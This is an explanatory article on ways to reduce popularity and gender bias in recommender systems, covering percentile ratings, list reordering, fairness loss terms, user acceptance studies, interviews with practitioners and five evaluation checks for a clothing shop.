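One repair to the data deals with high ratings that are concentrated on popular items. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, examined ratings of books, films, restaurants and businesses on Google Maps. In the film data, about 20% of the titles had 65% of the ratings. In all four datasets, the popular items also had most of the high ratings. Both the number of ratings and their high values can lead a model trained on such data to recommend popular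 items.

To test whether rating values matter separately from the number of ratings, the researchers changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating and kept the number of ratings the same. The recommendations then covered more items, but measured accuracy fell. Some of that fall may not reflect worse recommendations, because the test ratings were also skewed towards popular items.

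Their actual repair is gentler. It replaces each rating with its percentile among all the ratings of the same item. To calculate it, they sort the item's ratings from lowest to highest and use

percentile = 100 × position in the sorted list ÷ (number of ratings + 1)

Equal ratings all take the last position among them. If a popular film has the ratings 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the 3 is in position 1 and becomes 100 × 1 ÷ 6, or 17. The 4 becomes 33. The three 5s all take position 5 and become 83. Here is the same film beside a less popular one:

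| | Ratings | Percentiles | Average rating | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular film | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 17, 33, 83, 83, 83 | 4.4 | 60 |
| Less popular film | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 17, 33, 67, 67, 83 | 2.6 | 53 |

The gap between the averages almost disappears. A 4 for the less popular film now counts as much as a 5 for the popular one, since each is the highest rating anyone gave that film. The model can still learn which people liked a film more than others did, but it loses most of the evidence that one film is better than another, which matters if the popular film really is better.

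The method also fails when an item has few ratings or nearly identical ones. If five people all give a film one star, every rating becomes 83, so the film's average is higher than the popular film's 60. Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that the percentiles are unreliable in such cases, and they worked with fairly dense data, for example keeping only books with at least 10 ratings and restaurants with at least 20. A shop whose products are mostly new could not use the method as it stands. The method also would not help a model that learns only from clicks or purchases, because those records contain no ratings to convert.

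The researchers trained six algorithms on each of the four datasets, once with the original ratings and once with percentiles, and had each one recommend ten items to every user. Percentiles made exposure more equal in nearly every combination. The main exception was one algorithm on the restaurant data. Another algorithm, on the book data, recommended more books at least once but fewer at least ten times, because the same number of recommendations was spread over more books.

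Accuracy often improved as well. On the book data it rose for four of the six algorithms. Where it fell, the size of the loss varied:

| | nDCG | Items recommended at least once | Equality of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps businesses, a weighted factor model | −1.2% | +16.8% | +18.2% |
| Films, a method based on similar users | −7.6% | +48.1% | +76.2% |

Mansoury and colleagues call such losses negligible beside the gains in fairness. That seems right for the first row, but a film service might well object to the second. The tests can also mislead about future use, because the researchers split each person's ratings at random instead of by date. Nobody saw the new lists, so the results don't show whether people would watch the less popular films.

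### Reordering the list

The same study tested four existing reordering methods. A model first picked 20, 50 or 100 candidates for each person, and the reordering method chose the final ten. Longer candidate lists let the method choose items from further down the model's ranking, which made exposure more equal but lowered accuracy. They also took longer to reorder. On the film data, one method took 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20.

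FairMatch, a reordering method from 2020 that gives more places to items few people would otherwise see, did much better when the model had trained on percentiles:

| FairMatch on the film data | nDCG | Films recommended at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, 100 candidates | 0.068 | 25.3% |
| Percentiles, 20 candidates | 0.110 | 33.5% |

Using percentiles with a short candidate list produced final lists that were more accurate and covered more films. But this comparison changes both the ratings and the length of the candidate list. Part of the gain in accuracy must come from the shorter candidate list, because longer ones lowered accuracy whichever ratings the model used.

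In the same comparison on all four datasets, a second method was 38% to 208% more accurate with percentiles and 20 candidates, and took roughly a quarter of the time. Exposure became more equal on three datasets and about 12% less equal on the fourth, which covers Google Maps businesses.

Large percentage gains in fairness can be small in absolute terms when the starting value is near zero. With FairMatch, equality of exposure rose about eightfold, from 0.006 to 0.05, but exposure was still extremely unequal. The lists had room for more equality, since ten recommendations for each of 6,040 users make 60,400 places, enough to show each of the 3,706 films about 16 times. These repairs moved exposure only a small part of the way towards equality, though perfect equality would be a poor goal because some films suit few people.

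### Changing what the model learns

A fairness term makes unfairness part of what training tries to reduce:

loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

The builders choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for fairness. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap between groups of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.02. The loss is the error plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.05, the first model has the lower loss, 0.205 against 0.211. With λ at 0.5, the second does, 0.22 against 0.25. Wan and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on clothing and electronics reviews.

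*When Popularity Fails* (Raj, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) combines a fairness term with a change to the data. The method builds an extra viewing history for each person by sampling from the films they watched, with a preference for films that have few viewers. In the basic version, at one setting, a film with 9 viewers is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a film with 99. The paper's own version also gives more weight to groups of items that make up a small part of the collection. During training, a second program predicts a demographic trait from the model's internal numbers, and the model's loss is lower when the prediction is wrong.

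On film and book data, this raised nDCG for rarely chosen items by up to 69.8%, though the typical gain may be much smaller. Raj and colleagues describe overall accuracy as competitive with other methods, which could include a small loss. Vassøy and colleagues found that how well a trait is hidden inside the model is a poor predictor of how much the recommendations change.

Krause and colleagues take a simpler approach and give clearer figures for its downsides. They used a catalogue of 100 adult education courses and the choices of 284 people, 74% of them women. Some courses appealed much more to one gender. For example, women chose a class on vegan Black Forest cherry cake 38% of the times they saw it, and men 9%.

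Their model calculates a person's score for a course as

score = match with the person's tastes + general appeal + appeal to the person's gender

It learns all three parts from the choices. When it recommends courses, it leaves out the last part. The cake class then loses the bonus it had for women and the penalty it had for men, but a man who often chooses cooking classes can still see it near the top. The researchers compared this with an older method that works out how the average woman's tastes differ from the average man's and removes that difference from each person's representation:

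| | Average difference between women's and men's ranks for a course | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.80 | 0.73 |
| Older method | 2.24 | 0.72 |
| Gender part left out | 1.43 | 0.73 |

The differences in nDCG were too small to be significant, so on this test the adjustment barely reduced ranking quality. However, training the model requires data on people's gender. When Krause and colleagues kept the gender part in the final scores, the recommendations differed more between women and men than they did with a model trained without gender data.

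### Whether people like the adjusted recommendations

People may not welcome adjusted recommendations, even when those recommendations match past choices well. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 200 college students, using a system that suggested subjects to study based on Facebook likes. On average, the students preferred the version that used gender to the adjusted one.

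The two versions differed in more than how they handled gender. The first learned only from people of the same gender, while the adjusted one learned from everybody. The adjusted version also did not account for how common each subject was, so students may have disliked getting more unusual suggestions.

Krause and colleagues removed these differences and repeated the test in 2024 with 762 people in Germany. Each participant chose between courses ten times and then rated five recommendations. A random half got adjusted recommendations, and the other half got unadjusted ones. Women rated the unadjusted recommendations significantly higher, while men's ratings did not differ significantly. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of gender bias in recommenders, but this did not significantly change their ratings.

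It isn't clear whether women preferred the unadjusted list because of their gender or because they supplied most of the training data. A model that learns mainly from women should suit women best before any adjustment. Training it on equal numbers of women and men would help separate the two explanations. The overall average alone would have made it look as if everyone slightly disliked the adjustment.

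A low rating is also not enough to decide whether to adjust. If the aim is to suggest courses that people enjoy, the adjustment made the service worse for women. But men in the training data were more drawn to the soft-skills courses, and many of these, such as leadership classes, could help a career. If the aim is to give women the same chance of finding them, the provider should judge the repair by who enrols and what they gain, not by whether they like the courses immediately.

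### What engineers say about doing this work

Published repairs help only if companies use them. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent at most 10% of their working time on fairness. One said the harm their platform caused was "not so 'bad'", so they had no incentive to spend half their time on fairness.

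The engineers rarely used published measures. Some had no time to read the research, and others found it didn't fit their system. In a typical project they wrote more than five measures of their own. About half had trouble reusing measures from earlier projects, because colleagues hadn't explained what the code was for. They also had far too many groups to compare. One spoke of thousands, and another said most of the training data were too sparse to enforce fairness between groups.

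Some practitioners were wary of applying published repairs to a system already in use. "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster," one said. Yet the companies' own fairness teams usually joined a project only after the model had gone live, when changing the label would mean rebuilding the training data and the model. One engineer said they would normally remove a single input on request, but that anything more laborious needed a broader discussion. Teams that get fairness advice this late are therefore more likely to make small fixes, even when the fault is in the label.

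The engineers got on better with the legal teams, who came in at the start and gave clear instructions, including which personal traits to keep out of the model. Such a rule can hinder a repair, because the method Krause and colleagues tested requires people's gender during training, and comparing results for women and men requires it afterwards. A company could keep such data out of the live model and still allow its use in tests.

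Yan and colleagues don't claim that the answers are typical. The interviews took place in 2022, before the newer repairs existed, and the engineers who agreed to take part probably care about fairness more than most. Other engineers may therefore spend even less time on the problem.

### Five checks for a clothing shop

To avoid a late and expensive repair, a clothing shop could begin by writing down the outcome it wants. For example, it might count a recommendation as successful if the customer keeps at least one size of the item and is glad a month later to have bought it. It should also write down which groups of customers and suppliers it will compare and how large a gap it will accept. Making these choices before the results are in makes it harder to pick whichever measure looks best.

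The next check compares possible labels with that outcome, group by group. Suppose the shop follows up 1,000 purchases by customers in standard sizes and 1,000 by customers in plus sizes, with a survey corrected for who answers:

| | Standard sizes | Plus sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kept after the return deadline | 700 | 500 |
| Kept, and the customer is glad | 650 | 400 |

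If the shop counts every purchase as a success, it records about 1.5 successes for every real one in standard sizes and 2.5 in plus sizes. If it counts only kept purchases, the figures fall to 1.08 and 1.25. This label is much better, but it still overstates success, especially for plus-size customers, perhaps because some of them keep unwanted clothes when returns are expensive or inconvenient. If the shop uses it, it should keep asking a sample of customers whether they are glad they bought the clothes.

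After choosing a label, the shop compares its log with the customers it wants to serve. If plus-size customers make up 20% of them but supply only 8% of the records, counting each of their records 2.5 times and everyone else's 0.87 times restores the right proportions. Weighting can't show what people wanted if they looked once, found nothing in their size and never came back, so the shop has to ask some of them. It should also check the log for products it has hardly ever shown and for missing seasons.

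The fourth check is a test on later data. The shop might train the model on orders up to the end of August and test it on orders from October and November, once their return deadlines have passed. It should report exposure for each supplier and accuracy for each group, along with the spread within each group, because an average can hide how well the model works for people like Bea. If accuracy is lower for plus-size customers even though the log has plenty of their records, a fairness term is worth trying. If good products from small suppliers rank just below the last visible place, reordering the list may be enough.

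Past data can't show how customers will react to a new list, so the last check is an A/B test with separate results for each group. Each group must be large enough for the test to detect a change. If 5% of visitors buy something and keep it, detecting a change of half a percentage point takes about 30,000 visitors from each group for each version, by a common rule of thumb. If plus-size customers are a tenth of all visitors, the shop needs about 300,000 visitors per version.

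With fewer visitors, the shop could easily miss a loss. If the rate rises from 5% to 5.3% for nine-tenths of visitors and falls from 5% to 4% for the rest, the average still rises to 5.17%. The shop should also wait for the last return deadline before it chooses a version, because one that sells more clothes that don't fit can look better until customers return them.
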